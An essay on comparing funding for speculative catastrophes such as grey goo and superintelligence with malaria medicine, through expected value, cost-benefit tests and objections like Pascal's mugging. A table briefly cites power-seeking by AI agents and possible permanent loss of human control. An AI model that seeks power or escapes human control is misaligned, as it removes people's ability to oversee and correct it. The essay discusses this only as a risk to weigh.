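Nobody has a well-founded probability for grey goo, but a funder can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a grant. A $100 million programme that removed the whole risk would match malaria medicine only if the risk was at least 1 in 320,000. If the programme removed a hundredth of the risk, the risk would have to be at least 1 in 3,200. A risk that high is hard to believe for any period a grant made today could influence, because nobody is close to building a replicator and manufacturers have no use for one.

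Very cheap measures could still be worthwhile. If the risk from grey goo is one in a million, eliminating it would be worth up to $32 million at $4,000 a life. A rule against building free-living replicators might cost less than that, because industry doesn't want to build them.

Restricting useful nanotechnology would mean giving up much larger benefits. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics made a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. If the chance of that were one in a billion, the benefits of running the machine would outweigh the risk as long as they improved every life by more than about one part in a billion.

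### Why the first dollar buys more than the billionth

The effect of an extra dollar depends on how much others already spend. Suppose that spending 1 per cent more on a problem lowers the risk by *e* per cent of its current level. Economists call *e* an elasticity. One more dollar then lowers the risk by:

*e* × current risk ÷ current spending

The elasticity measures tractability, or how readily effort produces progress on the problem. Current spending indicates how neglected the problem is, since the same percentage increase costs less when few people are working on it.

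A hypothetical catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, and each 1 per cent increase in spending on prevention cuts that risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level (an elasticity of 0.01). If the world already spends $100 million on prevention, another $1 million lowers the risk by one in a million and prevents 8,000 expected deaths, at $125 each. If it already spends $10 billion, the same reduction costs $100 million, or $12,500 per death prevented. The extra money therefore does more good than malaria medicine in the first case but less in the second, although the danger is equally severe and probable in both.

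Neglect makes a risk a better target only if work on it can reduce the risk. Hardly anyone works on grey goo, but if no available project would make it less likely, the elasticity is zero and more work would have no benefit.

Returns fall partly because sensible funders pay for the best projects first, and partly because projects overlap. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a point,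 because less risk would remain.

With health spending, too, an extra donation might do only half as much good as the average suggests. In 2025 GiveWell's grants averaged about 16 times as much good as its benchmark, but it generally considered grants that it expected to do at least 8 times as much. A fair comparison looks at how much good the next dollar would do for each cause, rather than at the best past spending on one of them.

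### Calculations that count people alive today

Posner compared several disasters in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, explains that Posner divided what society spends each year to avoid a disaster by the loss it would cause. If the result is far below the disaster's actual annual probability, society is probably spending too little.

Posner considered an asteroid two kilometres across that would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million a life, the loss is $3 quadrillion. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the danger, which would equal the expected annual loss only if the yearly chance of impact were about 1 in 800 million. Scientists put that chance at about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world should spend more. His calculation counts only people who are already alive.

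In his calculation for a larger asteroid, Posner doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born, but valued each life at only $50,000, arguing that people treat risks below one in a million differently. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for this discount persuasive.

Parson also objected that Posner had compared spending with the whole expected loss, when he should have asked what more spending would achieve. If the elasticity is constant, the best amount to spend is:

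*e* × remaining risk × loss

If 1 per cent more spending on prevention reduces a risk by only 0.1 per cent, society should spend an amount equal to a tenth of the remaining expected loss. It should not spend anything on preventing a risk that cannot be reduced.

Posner set aside both self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific progress. That is still a fair reason to set aside grey goo, but developments in AI mean it no longer applies to superintelligence.

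Shulman and Thornley use the kind of cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

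1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years, in case the benefit comes only at the end, leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are alive now.

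The package passes the test even without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations. But the result depends on the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, and below about 0.06 the full benefit would no longer cover the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley base their figure on judgement rather than measurement. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know, and think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their own best estimate of the reduction is five times higher.

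The package passes a government's test, but malaria medicine saves lives more cheaply. If we count everyone in the world, the package saves about 5 million people in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is twenty times the cost of saving a life with malaria medicine, or four times with Shulman and Thornley's best estimate. The package would have other benefits, such as preventing smaller pandemics, but a donor who is free to help anyone still has a good reason to buy malaria medicine first, as long as it stays that cheap.

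AI accounts for only a small part of the package, up to $10 billion. On the same conservative assumptions, that spending would pass the government's test if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. To match malaria medicine, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. Someone could reasonably believe that AI safety research meets the first standard but not the second.

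The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches much larger sums. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones then accounts for how well the spending works. His main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

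On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This counts only people now alive. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 per cent and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. In the main case, the best level also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending is one-fifth as effective. A critic can therefore accept the model but reject its conclusion by assuming a lower risk or less effective spending.

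The zero-spending results depend on how effective Jones assumes the first dollars are. In the main case, spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years, roughly $2.8 trillion in the United States, lowers the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package is about twenty times more effective per dollar, though it covers more dangers. If a few cheap AI projects worked that well, some spending would be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

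*Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from November 2025, objects that work like Jones's assumes misaligned superintelligence will harm people. It says economists should also ask what incentives such a system would have to help people. A reader who finds this persuasive can lower the 1 per cent and see whether the answer changes.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even with a risk of about 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid it. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment removes the risk completely, so their result shows how much safety would be worth if money could buy it. Their conclusion that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal" also assumes that more spending would reduce the risk.

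### Calculations that rely on future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, counted their lives when he estimated the value of defending the Earth against asteroids. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he put the cost at about $2.50 per year of life saved. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* notes that he assumed the defence would work half the time.

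Matheny also wrote that asteroid defence would warrant $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, as quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). That range is plausible as the total annual loss. Parson reports an average of 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year from asteroids of all sizes, a loss of $5 billion to $50 billion if each life is valued at $5 million.

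In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) used much larger numbers. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, compared with 80 if we count only the 8 billion people alive now.

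This calculation assumes that the value of lives can be added together, and that creating a future life matters as much as preserving a present one. Many people reject the second assumption. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on it, because it could justify imposing extreme burdens on people today for tiny reductions in risk.

The calculation also assumes that humanity would survive all the other dangers of the next billion years. David Thorstad finds, according to Harris's *Summary* of his paper, that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If the chance of extinction stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about nine more centuries, rather than the ten million that the calculation assumes. Someone who thinks the present danger is severe can therefore claim anything like Bostrom's total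 only if they also expect the danger to fall sharply later.

If we count 10¹⁶ future lives, programme B matches programme A if it lowers the chance of extinction by just one in ten trillion. Even if grey goo has only a one-in-a-billion chance, removing 0.01 per cent of that chance would be enough. Superintelligence would still rank far above grey goo, but both could rank above toxic materials, as could almost any other extinction scenario that isn't strictly impossible. Many people take that as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. The case for distinguishing superintelligence from grey goo is clearer when it counts only people alive today.

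### Paying to test a weak link

Research can be worth funding before the programme it might support is worth funding. Suppose Programme B prevents 4,000 expected deaths if one doubtful assumption is true and none if it is false, and the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Overall, B prevents 400 expected deaths, so a funder should choose Programme A, which prevents 1,000.

If a study could find out whether the assumption is true, the funder would choose B in the 10 per cent of cases where it is and A in the rest. This would prevent an average of 0.1 × 4,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,300 deaths, 300 more than funding A without the study. At A's price of $100,000 per death prevented, the study would be worth up to $30 million, even though B is not yet worth funding.

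Even if the study detected a true assumption only half the time, it would be worth up to $15 million, provided it never gave a false alarm. But a study whose result could not change the funder's choice would be worth nothing for this decision.

Physicists did studies of this kind before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched and destroy the Earth. Parson shows how much the case for running the collider depended on the probability of this happening. Posner valued the collider's net benefits at $400 million before counting this risk. If the annual risk was 1 in 10 million, the expected loss was about $500 million, so the collider was not worth running. If the risk was 1 in 500 million, the expected loss was only $10 million. Parson guessed that the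 safety reviews and any delay cost between $100,000 and a few million dollars, which was very little for information that could reverse the decision.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent warned that some of the reviewers' risk limits were less reassuring than they seemed. A limit of 1 in 500 million on the annual risk of killing all 6 billion people still allows up to 12 expected deaths a year. Theory provided better reassurance, because it gave physicists reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form at all.

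Grey goo has already had several inexpensive checks, including the Royal Society's annex and Freitas's calculations. Another estimate of how fast replicators would heat the planet is unlikely to change funders' decisions, but news that a laboratory was trying to build a free-living replicator would change them. A modest effort to watch for such attempts is therefore easier to justify than a large defence programme.

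For superintelligence, much more depends on what research might find. Governments could avoid very costly restrictions if alignment methods kept working as models became more capable, but even sceptics would have a reason to accept the restrictions if those methods began to fail. Bostrom thought that analysing existential risks and possible responses might be the most cost-effective way to reduce them, and Bates's survey led to similar advice about AI. A funder could follow either recommendation without believing that the catastrophe is likely.

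The same reasoning can justify animal studies of carbon nanotubes, which save nobody directly but might change what manufacturers choose to make.

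## Objections to relying on expected value

In expected value calculations, a catastrophe's size can make up for its improbability. When we count 10¹⁶ future lives, even grey goo can outrank malaria medicine, so critics reasonably ask whether to trust the method elsewhere. The problem might be the method or the numbers people put into it.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue, is the best-known attack on relying on expected value. In it, a man demands the mathematician Blaise Pascal's wallet but has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over the wallet, which holds 10 livres, the man will bring him far more the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, but he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less believable because the man probably doesn't have that much.

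The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days in return for 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

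The mugger's promise is finite, so the problem does not depend on infinity. It arises because Pascal puts no upper limit on the value of happy days and keeps his probability fixed while the mugger promises more. Pascal's first response, lowering the probability as the promises grew, was better. If he had kept lowering it at least as fast as they grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him.

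Pascal could also have considered that another stranger with equally unlikely powers might reward people who keep their wallets. He has hardly any more reason to believe one story than the other.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future instead of magic. Suppose there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, and buying a stranger a drink has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction. Buying the drink then saves 10 lives in expectation. But the purchase might just as easily cause extinction through some other unlikely chain of events. A funder therefore needs a reason to think that a programme makes a catastrophe less likely on balance, not just that it might prevent one.

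### Fanaticism and timidity

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain can outweigh a certain modest gain. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many happy lives. A donor who maximises expected value and sets no limit on the value of those lives must choose the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

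*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9 per cent of the time. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

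Each exchange looks like a good deal, but together they are disastrous. Anyone who wants to escape the paradox has to accept one of these positions:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, means that the last ticket really is better than the first.
- **Timidity** means that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it.
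- **Non-transitivity** means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Timidity can require implausible judgements, even though it sounds like common sense. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine with a 10 per cent chance of switching on and saving 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it so that, when it switches on, it saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people otherwise. This is clearly an improvement. Each further redesign multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that it is no better than the original.

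If timidity comes from a limit on how good the world can be, it also makes the value of helping people depend on events they can't affect. Ending extreme poverty would be a trivial improvement if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies.

Recklessness also has strange results. Suppose a gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless person would give up any prize they won for another chance to play. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

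Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe, but they don't show that intuition is wrong about a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

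Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* responds to the paradox by comparing decision theories to physical theories. A physical theory can work well for everyday objects but fail at extremely small masses or extremely high speeds. Decision theories may similarly fail at extremely low probabilities and extremely high values. If so, a funder can use expected value to compare buying malaria medicine with reducing a 1 per cent risk of disaster, without trusting it in cases like Pascal's mugging.

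### Rules for ignoring very small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a simpler solution in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Monton also argues that because people live only once, long-shot gambles do not have time to average out.

Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but not for charity, because so many people make charitable decisions that even long shots will eventually succeed. His reply works for long shots that succeed or fail independently, such as research on many different diseases, but less well for extinction, because everyone who pays to prevent it is betting on the same event.

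A rule for ignoring small chances also has to specify how finely to divide the possibilities. A driver's chance of dying at a particular junction on a particular afternoon is tiny, but a driver who ignored every such chance would ignore the entire risk of dying on the road.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a better rule, which ignores only the best and worst outcomes, when the total chance of outcomes at least that good or that bad is below some threshold. But this rule has the bizarre result that creating one happy life with a probability just above the threshold beats creating 10⁸⁰ with a probability just below it. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for choosing which small chances to ignore either produces fanatical verdicts itself or leads to circular preferences.

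A better reason for ignoring some chances, given in Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, is that evidence often can't settle very small probabilities. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that a stranger is a magician, yet the choice changes the expected value a thousandfold. For extremely small risks, this supports the lack-of-evidence version of the critics' argument. It supports the argument much less for superintelligence, because low probabilities for alignment failure and disempowerment still left a risk of about 0.6 per cent.

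### The chance of making a difference

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the comparison between AI risk and Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, objects that the relevant probability is the chance that a particular action will prevent the disaster. Suppose a coin toss at the end of time will send everyone to heaven or hell. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, but a stranger who offers to influence the coin by magic is still a mugger. Thornley thinks the chance that work on AI safety will prevent disaster is not especially small.

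How small the chance of preventing a catastrophe looks depends on whose action we consider. In the break-even example, a $100 million programme had to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 320,000 to match malaria medicine. A $4,000 donor would fund one part in 25,000 of the programme and have about a one in 8 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, the programme's director would go ahead, but all 25,000 donors would refuse to fund it.

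Judging the whole programme makes more sense. People treat road safety this way, since a seatbelt is very unlikely to save a life on any one journey but much more likely to do so over a lifetime of driving. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large reward.

By this standard, Pascal's mugging is a weak objection to work on superintelligence but a strong one to expensive work on grey goo. If the risk from superintelligence is 1 per cent, a successful worldwide effort could lower it by tenths of a percentage point, and people routinely take precautions against dangers of that size. If the risk from grey goo is one in a billion, even complete success would lower it by only one in a billion, and the case for the work would depend on counting vast numbers of future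 people.

### Shrinking a fragile estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses and treat the result as the value of a donation. He compared this to choosing a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

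A beer-rating site he mentions avoids this error by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 to each beer's real reviews. The same formula would give the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out a more general version. It begins with a prior, which is what we would expect an action to achieve before seeing any estimate for it. The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

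adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior SD² + estimate ÷ error²) ÷ (1 ÷ prior SD² + 1 ÷ error²)

The standard deviation (SD) measures spread, and the error is the SD of the estimate. Suppose grants do 1 unit of good on average, with an SD of 1, and someone estimates that a new grant would do 100 units.

- If the error is 1, the adjusted value is (1 + 100) ÷ 2, or about 50.
- If the error is 10, the adjusted value is (1 + 1) ÷ 1.01, or about 2.

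The formula also gives Pascal little reason to pay a mugger who promises him a huge reward. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's promise of X units has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A promise of 10 units is then worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001, so the larger promise gives Pascal less reason to pay.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but disputed the shape of the prior. Karnofsky's examples use a normal distribution, or bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a grant does at least 50 units of good is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, and no amount of experience with charities could justify such confidence.

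The answer changes if we measure uncertainty in powers of ten. Suppose a typical grant does 1 unit of good, and the standard deviations of the prior and of the estimate's error are both a factor of ten. An estimate of 100 then shrinks to 10. If the standard deviation of the error is instead a factor of 100, the estimate shrinks to about 2.5. We should always lower poorly supported estimates of great benefit, but how much depends on the prior, which people have to choose.

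Ord also pointed out that adjusting an estimate is a way to calculate expected value properly, not a reason to abandon it. Karnofsky thought most donors could not make this adjustment with a formula, because nobody knows which past actions to compare a new one with. He gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence supported.

By that standard, lead and malaria programmes do very well. A programme on carbon nanotubes does not, because nobody knows how many deaths it would prevent, so an impressive estimate of its benefits should also shrink a great deal. Evidence including incidents, forecasts and measurements of AI research now supports the claim that the danger from superintelligence is serious. Estimates of how much a particular safety project would reduce that danger are much weaker, and should shrink more.

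In a comment on the 2011 post, Amodei wrote that most of the extreme technologies people feared were poorly understood and relatively far off. He thought the main question was whether anyone could do anything about them yet. His point still applies to grey goo but no longer to AI, as does Posner's reason for setting both dangers aside.

Karnofsky also came to take AI more seriously. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI first. A longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, says his views had changed "fairly dramatically". He had also reconsidered how much weight to give metrics and feedback when judging a project. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he has since joined Anthropic. His example shows that someone can distrust rough estimates and still choose to work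 on AI risk, although it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Doubt about someone's reasoning lowers an estimate that looks too good, but it can raise an estimate of risk that looks reassuringly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, the answer assumes that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

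P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The case where the argument is right adds about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is wrong adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

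A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

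The safety case for the Brookhaven collider included a calculation that put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion a year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. When the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found that part of the reasoning was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be left to observe a destroyed world. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

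*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to assess the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small figure may be correct if the theory behind it is, but we cannot be anywhere near that sure of the theory, so the figure is a poor guide to the actual risk.

Critics who are almost certain that grey goo is impossible face the same problem. If their argument puts the probability at one in a billion, then with the same chances of error as before, the risk is about one in a million. That could justify a very cheap ban on free-living replicators, but not a $100 million programme. Independent arguments reduce the uncertainty, because a flaw in one doesn't affect the others. The difficulty of building a replicator and the lack of a motive for building one are largely independent, so the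 true risk may well be lower.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong can raise or lower larger estimates. Suppose a sceptic calculates a 0.6 per cent risk from superintelligence, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 5 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 per cent + 0.1 × 5 per cent, or about 1 per cent. The same allowance lowers a pessimist's estimate from 90 per cent to 81.5 per cent.

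Ord and colleagues apply the test to their own paper and find that, even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the risk is still about one in 10 million. Karnofsky objected that such reasoning sounds more cautious than it is. He thought the discount should depend on how far a claim departs from what we would otherwise expect, not on a convenient figure such as 90 per cent.

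The two methods have more in common than this dispute suggests. The probability of disaster if the argument fails is what we would believe without the argument, so it works like Karnofsky's prior. In both methods, a weak argument should leave us close to our initial estimate, whether it claims an enormous benefit or a negligible risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what that estimate should be, and past experience gives little guidance for a technology without precedent.

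### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad, who doubted that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement, also disputes the enormous value that some people place on preventing extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that correcting three errors substantially lowers that value.

One error is to confuse the risk over a limited period with the risk over the whole future. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depended on lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point. For the chance of surviving all ten million centuries of his billion-year future to rise by that much, it must end up at least 1 in 100 million, which requires an average risk per century below about 1 in 540,000. A grant that makes only the next few years safer may achieve far less than Bostrom's figure suggests.

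Another error is to ignore the dangers that would remain. If a programme cut this century's risk from 10 to 9 per cent and the risk in every later century stayed at 10, humanity's expected survival would rise only from 9 centuries to 9.1. With a billion people at a time, each living for a century, the extra tenth of a century would add 100 million future lives. The programme would also save an expected 80 million people alive today, so counting the future roughly doubles the benefit. If there were no other dangers for a billion years, the same programme would save 100 trillion future lives, a million times as many.

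The remaining error in many calculations is the assumption that future people will fill whatever space is available. Birth rates may stay low, leaving far fewer people than the planet could support.

The larger totals therefore require the danger to fall sharply later. Thorstad calls this the "Time of Perils" hypothesis in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, on his blog Reflective Altruism. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a modest chance of reaching such safety keeps the expected value enormous. If that chance is 1 per cent, the programme in the example saves about a trillion future lives in expectation, 10,000 times the figure with constant risk.

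The reply is right about the arithmetic, and 1 per cent is too large to dismiss as tiny. According to an online summary, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* also argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine the case for caring about the far future. But nearly all the value now comes from one hopeful scenario that nobody can test, and Karnofsky's approach would greatly reduce such an estimate. A funder can avoid the dispute by counting only people alive today, since Thorstad's three corrections do not affect the 80 million.

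### Precautionary rules

People who would rather protect against a catastrophe than argue about its probability often appeal to a precautionary principle, which has many versions. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that each version specifies how bad the damage must be, how much evidence must link an activity to that damage, and what remedy should follow. The table applies this structure to three dangers and adds the risks of each remedy.

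| Danger | Damage | Evidence | Possible remedy | Risk from the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey goo | Destruction of the biosphere | Theory, with no working replicator | Ban free-living replicators | Small, because industry doesn't need them |
| Superintelligence | Permanent loss of human control | Rapid progress and some power-seeking by AI agents | Pause or ban development | Delayed medical advances, or secret development by less careful groups |
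| Long carbon nanotubes | Cancer in workers | Tumours in rats and mice | Limit exposure or choose other materials | Less-tested substitutes |

Manson was especially critical of the version of the precautionary principle that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. The remedy might also lead to a catastrophe, so the principle rules it out too. A ban on advanced AI, for example, could conceivably leave humanity unable to stop an engineered pandemic. Manson compared this to the objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God that some other god might punish the believer.

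Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry that their own argument might forbid dropping a pencil in case this destroys the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. A sensible precautionary rule therefore needs some reason to think an activity is more dangerous than the alternatives. Regulators who ask for such a reason are again comparing probabilities, if only roughly.

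The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precautionary principles would paralyse governments, because every option carries risks. Restricting the pesticide DDT protects wildlife but can make it harder to control malaria. For catastrophes he favours a narrower rule, under which regulators take very bad outcomes seriously even when they are unlikely, and add a margin of safety that reflects its cost and the new risks it creates. When regulators can't estimate probabilities at all, he thinks it sometimes makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case.

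That last rule is attractive when the safest option requires little sacrifice, but it gives less guidance when every option could end in catastrophe. Some people believe that both building superintelligence and doing without its help could end that way. Refusing to estimate the probabilities does not avoid the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgements.

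A hypothetical example shows how to include the risks of a precaution. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and a ban on advanced AI would delay its cure by five years. The delay would cause 5 million deaths, so the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points to save as many people alive today. On these figures, someone who thinks a ban would halve a 1 per cent risk of extinction should support it, but someone who thinks developers would just move to countries without a ban should not, even if both agree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

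This calculation should also include Pinker's warning that false alarms can themselves cause disasters. His warning counts most against drastic measures such as bans, and much less against better tests of AI systems or extractor fans in nanotube factories, which would do little harm if the danger were imaginary.

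## Whether concern about one risk takes money and attention from another

A foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both AI safety and removing lead paint. Lead paint and malaria compete for money in the same way, so this gives no special reason to neglect speculative dangers. Pinker's "finite budget" and Nordmann's point about scarce ethical concern imply the stronger claim that worrying about improbable catastrophes leaves known harms with less money or attention than they would otherwise get.

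A grant to reduce one risk can do net harm if it takes money from work on another. Suppose a $1 million grant for AI safety prevents 100 deaths in expectation, and the same sum spent on malaria medicine would save 250 people, at $4,000 a life. If all the money would otherwise have gone to malaria programmes, the grant leads to 150 more deaths on balance. If only a fifth would have gone to them, and the donor would have kept the rest, malaria programmes save 50 fewer people and the grant saves 50 on balance. The grant does net harm only if more than 40 per cent of the money would have gone to malaria programmes.

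### Britain after the grey goo headlines

In 2003, remarks by Prince Charles led to "banner headlines" about tiny robots turning the planet into grey goo, as Ryan recalled in *Nanotechnology* (2004). That June, Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, who was himself mainly worried about grey goo, commissioned the study by the two academies. According to Hansard (2005), the official record of Parliament, he wanted them to summarise the science, say which applications might arrive and when, and identify any health, environmental, ethical or social problems.

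Campaigners suspected another motive. Thomas (2004), in *Nanotech report raises red flags*, wrote that Sainsbury hoped to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. If so, the plan failed, because the academies concentrated on nanoparticles. Ryan, a member of their working group, wrote that it wanted much more funding for toxicity research and a new centre to carry it out. By then Prince Charles had also moved on to health, comparing nanotechnology with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

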